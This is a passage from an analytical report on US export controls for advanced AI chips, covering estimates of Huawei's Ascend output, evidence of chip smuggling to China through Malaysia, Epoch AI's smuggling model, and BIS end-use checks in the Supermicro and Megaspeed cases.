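BIS had told foundries to treat more than 50 billion transistors in a product with HBM as a warning sign. But chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit, so a customer could get a controlled chip without triggering the warning.

### What foundries and packaging firms must now check

The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. It presumes that any logic chip made on an advanced process is a controlled AI chip, whatever the customer says about it. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to ship the chip without a license has to overcome that presumption, and there were three main ways to do so:

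- **An approved designer.** The design company has applied to BIS, and a government committee has accepted it.
- **An authorized designer.** The company has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of mostly allied countries, and no parent company in China, Macau or other countries of concern. It must also give the foundry information about its orders, which the foundry passes on to BIS.
- **A count of transistors.** The foundry, or a packaging firm that BIS has approved, vouches for the finished chip.

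BIS chose facts that these companies can check. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging firm.

Authorized status was meant to be temporary. Starting April 13, 2026, a designer would have to apply for approval to hold it, and would lose it 180 days after applying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) then moved the start date to December 31.

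The November 2026 rule closed some of the other routes. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), vouching for the finished chip is generally no longer enough if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, another country already under chip controls, or Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The designer itself must be approved or authorized. Otherwise, the foundry needs a license to ship the designer's data center chips anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that Israeli designers cannot be authorized because Israel is not in an eligible group of countries, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

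Under these rules, Sophgo's orders would have needed a license simply because Sophgo was Chinese. TSMC would not have had to judge the chip's performance or guess that Huawei was behind the order. A front company in Taiwan with a hidden Chinese owner would be harder to catch because it could look like an authorized designer. Requiring every designer to apply gives BIS a chance to trace the ownership itself, and BIS also learns from the foundries' reports who is ordering what.

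Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switch chips and a server processor from TSMC. These are not AI chips, but every wafer TSMC makes for Huawei leaves SMIC more capacity to make Ascend AI chips.

### China's supply of HBM

By 2025 Huawei had a large stock of dies and a domestic foundry that could make more, but most of its HBM came from South Korea. A December 2024 BIS rule cut off the legal supply. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked for looser controls on HBM and the tools for making it, but not for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers.

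Prices suggest that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become worse. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a card with its upcoming Ascend 950DT chip, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. Chinese chipmakers were buying HBM on the gray market for several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Several of them raised their prices at once, and industry sources blamed the memory shortage, although strong demand could also explain high prices.

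No Chinese company could make HBM in volume as of late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT had sent samples of a recent type, HBM3E, to several chip designers, but only 20 to 30 percent of its output worked, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. A smaller firm, XMC, has been building an HBM line since early 2024 with no confirmed production. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but does not name the manufacturer.

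This makes the 240,000 chips that Epoch AI expects from Chinese-made HBM in 2026 look uncertain, since it assumes the memory comes from CXMT and XMC. The figure is also very sensitive to timing. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis estimate that CXMT's monthly HBM production will rise from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, and it allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Treating those wafer figures as year-end levels and adding the five-month delay cuts the 2026 estimate by three-quarters. If CXMT is a few months late, much of the remaining output will slip into 2027.

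If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output could reach about 1 million H100e in 2028 by the same model, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times that much memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise that share to about 11 percent.

### How the forecasts have fared

Huawei has never released a production total like the ones Nvidia and Amazon have given for some of their chips, so old estimates of its production can only be checked against newer ones.

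| Year | Earlier figures | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 200,000 (reports cited by Blablová and Rahman) | 507,000 (Patel and colleagues) |
| 2025 | 200,000 (US Commerce Department); 300,000–400,000 (people familiar with Huawei's plans) | 800,000 (Epoch AI) |
| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 (Patel and colleagues); 1 million (McGuire's middle case) | 1.5 million (Epoch AI) |

Early estimates were consistently lower than later ones. The Commerce Department published its estimate in June 2025, and three months later Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called it "significantly off the mark". The department's estimate may cover only chips with Chinese-made dies, which would explain some of the gap. Epoch AI's total for 2025 is almost the same as theirs, but it uses some of SemiAnalysis's inputs, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

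In December 2025, McGuire assumed 400,000 chips for that year in his middle case and 800,000 in his high case. Patel and colleagues had already published a figure of 805,000, although McGuire described his high case as double the highest public estimate. He attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, which is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026. His high case for 2026 was 2 million, so Epoch AI's estimate falls midway between his two scenarios.

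Patel and colleagues were wrong about Huawei's total for 2026 if Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips is right, but they were right that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Huawei's output. Half of those chips do not use HBM, and the 750,000 that do are slightly fewer than all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025.

Huawei's own statements are of limited help in counting its chips. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his earlier worries about the lack of advanced domestic chips. But Huawei still had large stocks of Taiwanese dies and Korean memory at the time. A Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 is more useful. The figure matches Epoch AI's estimate, although it is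 a sales target rather than a count of chips.

All of these estimates put Huawei's output of computing power at a small fraction of Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts its estimate of 1.5 million Ascends into 880,000 H100e. It bases the comparison on speeds in FP8, an 8-bit number format, except for the 910C, where it uses 16-bit speeds because that chip does not natively support FP8. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, which puts Huawei at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's total, and no more than 6 percent at the extremes of the estimate. McGuire's high case also gives 4 percent. Huawei's usable percentage is probably lower because its software is less mature. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not complete the run even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

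The uncertainty matters more for estimates of China's total computing power. McGuire's two cases for 2026 differ by a million chips, and neither includes smuggled Nvidia chips. On paper, the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

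## Malaysian trade records and the estimates of smuggling to China

Smuggled chips are missing from both Huawei's output and Nvidia's declared sales to China, so estimating their number requires other evidence, such as customs records. A shipment from one country to another should appear in the trade statistics of both. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 comparison of such records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia.

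### How smuggling could produce the gap

A smuggler moving servers from Malaysia to China has more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs. Since 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Even before that, a false label helped hide a breach of US rules. Selling the chips within China is legal, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), so an importer there can declare the servers accurately. Chinese officials also reportedly often ignore gray-market imports.

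In October 2026, Malaysian officers found 30 servers with AI chips in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork listed them as electric components bound for another Asian country. If the servers had been shipped, Malaysia might have recorded them as exported components while the other country might have recorded them as imported servers.

To compare two countries' trade records, an analyst has to match the categories of goods. International customs codes have six digits, and countries add further digits that often differ from one country to another. Heading 8471 covers computers of every kind, from tablets to AI servers. When Tom's Hardware looked at Taiwan's growing exports to Malaysia in 2025, the public data gave totals only for whole headings, so the same figure included cheap notebooks and Nvidia servers.

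The price per machine can help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. The 30 servers in the October seizure were worth about $400,000 each. In another case, US prosecutors described a shipment of 27 servers worth $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. Ordinary servers usually cost far less, so a high average price suggests AI hardware, though it doesn't identify the chip.

### Innocent explanations

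Some lawful causes of a mismatch are too small to matter here. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the declared value and exporters usually don't, but the difference is normally a few percent. A server that leaves in December and arrives in January is recorded in different years, which affects only the start and end of the period. A trader may also buy servers in Malaysia and resell them at a profit before they reach China. Even if that doubled the price, $0.6 billion of exports would become only $1.2 billion of imports.

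Indirect trade is a more serious problem, because customs offices generally attribute imports to the country that made the goods, while exporters declare the destination they know about. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has assembled server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor since 2023, and Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there at the end of 2024, with an output of up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce (2025). Suppose a factory in Johor lawfully sells ordinary servers to a Hong Kong trader, who sells them to a company in Shenzhen. Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong, and China would record an import from Malaysia, because international statistics treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories, as AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) points out. To rule out lawful resales as the explanation for the gap, an analyst would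 check how much of it Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore could account for.

The same rule can also hide smuggling. If a smuggler ships California-built servers to China through Malaysia, a truthful Chinese import record would list the United States as their origin, so they would not be counted in the Malaysian figure.

Company-level records show that some of the suspicious trade is real. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips* used trade records, mostly from Malaysia and Indonesia, to trace unlabeled but high-priced servers from a Malaysian electronics manufacturer to a new firm in China. But if those shipments appear in Malaysia's own export data, they are already counted in the $0.6 billion and don't help explain the gap.

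Smuggling probably explains much of the gap, because the gap is too big to be due to differences in valuation and the smuggling routes are well documented. The two totals alone don't show how much of it smuggling explains. If the whole $3.2 billion were AI servers, they would hold roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100e at the prices in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases. Some of these servers may also appear in those cases, so this estimate can't simply be added to the total from the list.

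Malaysian customs has intercepted far less than that. By October 2026 it had linked one suspected syndicate to seizures of just over $25 million in at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That is less than 1 percent of the gap.

### Tracing shipments and mapping destinations

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual shipments instead of comparing totals. It used trade data that named the chips and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total.

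Two Hong Kong companies received most of the goods, and one of them traded $8.7 million worth in a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some of the most valuable shipments had no recorded weight or freight cost, or had suspiciously round values. But some of the chips had gone from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing plants, so part of the journey could have had a legitimate purpose.

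This evidence is much more specific than a gap between national totals because it identifies a chip, a route and a buyer. But it covers very little of the trade. $13.4 million would buy around 500 H100s at about $25,000 each. C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, so it would miss a server that a smuggler labeled as electronic components. It says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

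Customs data can also show roughly where AI chips end up. In October 2026 Epoch AI released a dataset that combines countries' customs records with estimates of domestic production. By its estimates, 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China, counting chips that China made itself.

Raw trade figures can be a poor guide to where chips are used. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* shows Hong Kong importing $61 billion of processors in 2023 and the United States less than $15 billion. Hong Kong re-exports much of what it buys, and many of the chips used in the United States arrive inside finished machines, which are recorded under other customs codes.

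Even a careful map of where advanced AI chips are would understate China's share by about three percentage points if it missed every smuggled chip in Epoch AI's central estimate.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's April 2026 model estimates that computing power equivalent to 660,000 H100 chips was smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the interval would be more than half. The model excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

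The model estimates smuggling in two separate ways. The first, which Epoch AI calls diversion, starts from chips leaving lawful supply chains. The second, resale, starts from the gray market inside China. Both are meant to measure the same quantity, because a smuggled chip has to leave a lawful channel and then reach a Chinese buyer.

Epoch AI collected 12 diversion cases from indictments and news investigations, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Alleged diversion by Supermicro employees accounts for about 141,000 H100e, and chips apparently missing from the data centers of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, account for 111,000. The other ten cases add about 30,000 H100e, and the smallest of them involves a college student and six A100s.

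The calculation is roughly:

Smuggled total = computing power in known cases × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ share of smuggling detected

Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and that between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips did. It then discounts the total for false or exaggerated reports, assuming a median accuracy of 80 percent. As in its model of Nvidia's sales, it repeats the calculation many times with different values. The resulting estimate for diversion has a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

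### The detection rate

The least certain input is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. Suppose, using a round number for illustration, that the known cases come to 150,000 H100e after all the discounts.

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled | Undetected part |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e | 1.35 million |
| 25% | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 | 100,000 |
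| 80% | about 190,000 | about 40,000 |

The evidence is the same in every row, but the total in the first row is eight times that in the last.

Epoch AI gives two ranges for this rate. Its main text has a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent with a median of 25 percent, and a note has 10 to 60 percent with a median of 24.5 percent. The note's numbers are more consistent with each other if the rate follows a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that Epoch AI uses elsewhere in the model. The median is then the square root of the product of the two ends, which is 24.5 percent for 10 and 60 percent and about 28 percent for 10 and 80 percent. The choice of range mostly affects the low end of the total. In the illustration, raising the rate from 60 to 80 percent removes only about 60,000 H100e, while lowering it from 25 to 10 percent adds 900,000.

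No one has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI based its estimate partly on the rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25 percent, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33 percent. It chose financial crimes over drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier transactions. That is sensible, but these rates may still be a poor guide to a trade so concentrated that Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the known total. A detection rate of 25 percent would mean that the undiscovered trade is three times as large as everything found so far. If big operations are easier to find than small ones, the true total could be much lower than this rate implies.

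Cases take a long time to become public. For example, BIS held up some Supermicro shipments well before the charges appeared. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information alleged in November 2026 that a network involving Megaspeed had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the claim.

These were H100s, H200s and some A100s, while most of the missing Megaspeed chips in Epoch AI's list were newer Blackwells, so the two groups may barely overlap. If the allegation is true and most of the chips arrived by the end of 2025, Epoch AI's lower bound of 290,000 H100e is probably too low, and its median may be as well.

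### The market inside China

The resale estimate multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, and The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have restricted chips, though its reporter spoke to only 11. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and a wider range, 20 to 200, in 2025, when fewer reports gave a number.

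Sales per vendor are even less certain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025, when the US government stopped sales of the H20, the model allows for much larger dealers. The Financial Times had reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered the market in that period and that one seller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of them.

Some Chinese companies presumably arrange their own smuggling without these vendors. To account for them, Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through the visible market, and divides the vendors' total sales by that share. For example, if 75 vendors sold an average of 2,000 chips a year each, their sales would total 150,000 chips a year, and the estimate for all smuggled chips would be about 183,000.

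The resale-based estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The high end is very high because the method multiplies two uncertain numbers. Dealers may also exaggerate their stock, and if they sell to each other, the method can count the same chip twice.

### Combining the two estimates

Epoch AI takes one result from each side and averages them, giving more weight to the diversion side because indictments contain specific quantities. Repeating this many times produces the combined figure of 660,000. Both sets of results have a long tail of very large values, and averaging brings some of these values into the middle of the distribution. Epoch AI acknowledges that this raises the median and narrows the interval.

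The effect is clearest at the low end, where the combined interval starts at 290,000, higher than both the diversion interval (180,000) and the resale interval (230,000). Averaging the two estimates gives a very low result only when both are low, which rarely happens if their errors are independent.

There are good reasons to doubt that the two sides are independent. Five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence. These five total only about 9,000 H100e, but the full overlap may be much larger. The Financial Times described Supermicro servers on sale in China in the same months when prosecutors say Supermicro employees were diverting them. The model averages the two sides, so it does not count those servers twice, but the overlap makes the agreement between the sides weaker confirmation than it looks. If reporters and their sources tended to exaggerate, both sides would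 be too high.

A more cautious method would use one side or the other in each run instead of averaging them. The lower end would then fall between 180,000 and 230,000, and the upper end between 1.6 million and 2.3 million.

Many of the inputs are also unproved. In one of the firmer cases, the Texas company Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty in October 2025. They admitted exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. Epoch AI counts only the 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. At the prices used in its sales estimates, $160 million would buy 5,000 to 6,400 chips, so perhaps a third arrived. If the same share of the Supermicro servers arrived, even Epoch AI's lower assumption of half would be too high, though a single case in which investigators seized some of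 the goods is weak evidence about the others.

### CNAS and ChinaTalk

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), contains the best-known earlier estimate. Grunewald and Fist modeled two smuggling routes for 2024. In the first, shell companies buy modest quantities of chips from resellers and send them on to China. In the second, front companies set up as cloud providers buy larger quantities directly from server makers and send some of them on. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips smuggled that year.

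As a separate check, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers mentioned stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implies almost 100,000 chips in total. They treat this mainly as evidence that a market exists. Some listings were probably fake, and the largest deals would not be advertised online. In 2023, when chip smuggling was still small, they gave a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their central estimate therefore rose more than tenfold in under two years.

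ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and its own model for 2025. The table uses Epoch AI's conversions, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | Grunewald and Fist: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
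| 2024, H100e | Grunewald and Fist: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Through 2025, H100e | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates differ less in number of chips than in computing power because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch AI thinks about 83 percent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and the rest mostly older A100s, while the CNAS model implies about 67 percent. ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, so its total is higher than the sum of the two earlier estimates in the table. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips were Blackwells, each equal to roughly two and a half H100s. That assumption accounts for nearly half of the difference between its estimate and ChinaTalk's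 that year.

The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, and Epoch AI's resale model uses the CNAS ranges for vendors and sales. Adding the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. This 30 percent change from a single case is a good reason to doubt the fairly narrow interval for 2025.

Prices offer a rough check that doesn't depend on counting cases. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 typically sold for about 1.3 times the original price and arrived within weeks, which suggests that supply was keeping up with demand. H200 server prices tripled in the year to October 2026. This may mean that arrests and seizures have made smuggling harder, but a surge in demand would also raise prices.

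### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia has disputed that much smuggling takes place. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to an opinion article in CyberScoop. Nvidia also told The Information that it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", according to an AFP report carried by HeadTopics, *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*.

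Prosecutors have since presented a good deal of evidence. They unsealed the Hao Global case in December 2025 and later charged the Supermicro employees in a case involving $2.5 billion of servers. In October 2026 they charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Lui's indictment alleges false end-user documents, and the charges remain unproved. But Hao Global and its founder pleaded guilty, which is enough to show that Huang's statement was wrong as a general claim.

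Nvidia may still have been unaware of particular schemes, because other companies resell many of its chips. Grunewald and Fist argue that US law gives exporters little reason to look further, because criminal penalties apply only to willful violations. A company that investigates its resellers may lose sales and learn things that put it at legal risk. If it makes only the required checks, it can truthfully say it has seen no evidence of smuggling.

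## Supermicro and Megaspeed: what inspections and inventories establish

Supermicro and Megaspeed are by far the largest cases on Epoch AI's list, so its smuggling estimate depends heavily on the quality of the evidence about them. In both cases people went to see the hardware, but the visits did not establish where it was.

### How an end-use check works

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to the foreign buyer of a controlled product. BIS makes a few of these checks before shipment, to find out whether the buyer is reliable, and most of them afterward, to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer still has them.

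The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes the procedure in five steps. Suppose an American company has sold 100 servers to a data center in Malaysia. A BIS specialist selects the sale from shipping records, license files and intelligence reports. The specialist then notifies the Malaysian government, the buyer or both, and an officer schedules a visit with the US embassy's help. The officer goes to the data center, looks for the servers and collects evidence such as photographs. The specialist files the result with a proposed rating, which a supervisor must approve. If the rating is bad, the specialist puts the companies on a watch list and may open an investigation.

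A favorable rating means the buyer has the goods and is using them as the rules allow. An unfavorable rating means the officer saw signs of misuse or diversion. If the officer could not find the company, get into the building, or work out what had happened to the goods, the rating is "unverified".

Export control officers, whom BIS posts to American embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. Special agents and visiting "sentinel" teams make others, as do staff of the International Trade Administration, a sister agency whose main job is to promote American exports. In a report on firearms, Congress's audit office, GAO, warned that BIS gave the trade agency's staff no guidance and could not be sure they were qualified and impartial.

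### How many checks BIS makes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. All but 54 took place after shipment. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-shipment check for every 565 applications. The totals cover everything BIS controls, from firearms to machine tools, and only some of the checks concerned AI chips.

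A year earlier, export control officers had made more than 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to a bill reproduced on Congress.wiki. In 2025 they made about 1,600, or 88 percent of all checks that year, so the number they made rose less than a comparison of 1,400 with the 2025 total suggests.

BIS checks less than 1 percent of the items exported each year, so it matters which ones it picks. The inspector general's auditors found that specialists mostly chose shipments by searching spreadsheets by hand, and that their methods differed. One looked at sales up to 12 months old and another at sales up to five years old.

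The auditors also reviewed 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officers had rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified, so they could not complete about one in seven. The auditors examined the paperwork for 157 checks and found that 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in BIS's system. Staff later found documents for 79 of those but found nothing for seven, not even the officer's report.

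The audit covers a different trade, in years when new Russia sanctions had overloaded BIS staff, so the agency may handle chips better. But record-keeping matters for chips too. If an officer rates a Malaysian data center favorable and nobody files the serial numbers, the check won't help trace a server that turns up in Shanghai a year later.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is growing. GAO counted 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the bureau requested $239 million for defense-related work, about twice the 2024 amount. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that Congress approved an extra $44 million and new officers for Taiwan and Finland, and that the administration wants 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027. Those positions include licensing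 and other work as well as inspections.

### The Supermicro charges

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro, the California server maker, with conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. One of the three, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board. Supermicro is not a defendant.

Epoch AI describes the $2.5 billion as the value of the hardware that went to a pass-through company, which was redirecting servers to China. Supermicro's invoices can establish that figure, but establishing how many servers then reached China requires evidence from further along the route. A conspiracy charge doesn't require prosecutors to show that every server got there.

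Prosecutors also allege that the scheme included showing auditors dummy equipment instead of the real servers. An auditor who only counts machines can confirm that about the right number are present and that they look like servers. To confirm that they are the machines the customer bought, the auditor has to read the serial numbers on the hardware and compare them with the seller's list. Running a program on the machines would also help, because dummy equipment can't do this.

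Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation, led to guilty pleas from Hao Global and its founder. Prosecutors alleged that another defendant helped organize inspections of mislabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell the inspectors not to say that the goods were going to China. The guilty pleas don't settle this allegation, because it concerns someone else. Because the inspectors were working for the people moving the chips, they could have confirmed that the goods were in the warehouse, but their statements about the destination would not have been reliable evidence.

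Checks before a sale can be more effective than inspections after it, because a seller can refuse an order if the buyer looks doubtful, while an inspector who arrives a year later has to establish where the goods went. In another case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 and named fake buyers in Thailand. About 600 of the servers had chips that needed a license for export to China. An unnamed company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, according to Gerut, and a later order for 500 servers also failed.

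The Supermicro case is still open, and Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reported in October that a broker in the $2.5 billion case had pleaded guilty. The Trump administration has charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

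### Counting Megaspeed's chips

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers. Its customers include the Chinese company Alibaba, and US rules allowed that kind of rental until recently. Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023 and had $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, but soon became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It made most of its early purchases from the American branch of a Chinese company under US sanctions, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a copy of a New York Times investigation.

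Bloomberg reporters compared Megaspeed's imports with what other people had counted or seen. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) and Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) summarize the first results. Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026) adds later ones.

| What someone counted | Chips |
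|---|---|
| Imports in Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, 2023 to November 2025 | at least 136,000 |
| Blackwell chips among those imports | more than 68,000 |
| Nvidia's count of chips sold to Megaspeed through partners | about 86,000 |
| Blackwell chips that Nvidia staff saw at Megaspeed's data centers | a few thousand |

Bloomberg found that the count Nvidia gave US officials was 50,000 short. Subtracting 50,000 from 136,000 gives the third figure, 86,000, which is a count of sales, not an inventory of Megaspeed's sites. The shortfall shows that Nvidia either did not know how many of its chips one of its biggest customers in the region had bought or did not tell officials, but it does not show that 50,000 chips left Malaysia.

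The Blackwell figures are better evidence that chips were not where they should have been. At least 17,544 of the imported Blackwells arrived in November 2025, perhaps after Nvidia's staff visited. More than 50,000 others had arrived earlier, but the staff saw only a few thousand, so roughly 50,000 Blackwells were not in the data centers they visited.

Nvidia has offered storage as an explanation. It said its staff had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the chips in storage made up the difference. The timing of the purchases gives this explanation some support. Megaspeed bought most of its chips in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start (the Trump administration scrapped it). A company rushing to beat that deadline could easily end up with more servers than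 it had room for. Even so, 50,000 Blackwells cost around $2 billion, which is a lot of money to leave idle for six months.

The chips may also have been in data centers that Nvidia's staff didn't visit. Megaspeed's descriptions of its sites differ from the list Nvidia gave to Washington. Two of the eight data center operators on that list told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. The hardware may have been moved elsewhere, it may have been there under another company's name, or Nvidia's list may have been wrong.

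Part of the gap could come from the import data. Because the total combines two countries' records, a server that went from Malaysia to Indonesia might appear twice. The total probably doesn't count the two dies in each Blackwell as separate chips, which would also inflate it. The November 2025 shipments were worth $787 million, or about $45,000 per chip, which is a plausible price for a whole Blackwell but far too high for a single die.

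Megaspeed could also have resold some chips to another company in the region, legally or illegally, or sent them to China. In December 2025, Bloomberg reported no clear evidence that Megaspeed had sent any to China. Nvidia and the server makers could narrow the possibilities considerably by matching the serial numbers of everything they sold to Megaspeed against the machines at its sites.

### From the first visit to the Entity List

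BIS had suspicions about Megaspeed long before Bloomberg published its numbers. In September 2024 a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data center in Malaysia and found Nvidia equipment still in its original boxes, according to Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of reporting by The New York Times. The visit confirmed that the equipment was there, as an end-use check is meant to do, but it left officials worried that someone might ship the boxes elsewhere afterward. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

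In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June its agents inspected the site with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Commerce and Justice departments gave this account in a joint statement in November 2026, reported in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

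Nvidia says that it has refused to sell to Megaspeed since June 2025, and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send the company parts and replacements. The refusal did not keep new chips from reaching Megaspeed, which imported 17,544 Blackwells in November 2025. Nvidia's refusal is not enough unless its distributors, which handle most of the trade according to Tom's Hardware, also refuse.

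Nvidia's public assurances weakened. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the chips were where they were supposed to be. A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them and would visit again.

A no-sell list also covers only the companies named on it. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that Nvidia applied in April 2026 for a license to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service, a Chinese company with ties to Megaspeed and Alice Huang. The company was not on the list, though its ownership history leads back in part to an investment firm that Huang's sister controlled.

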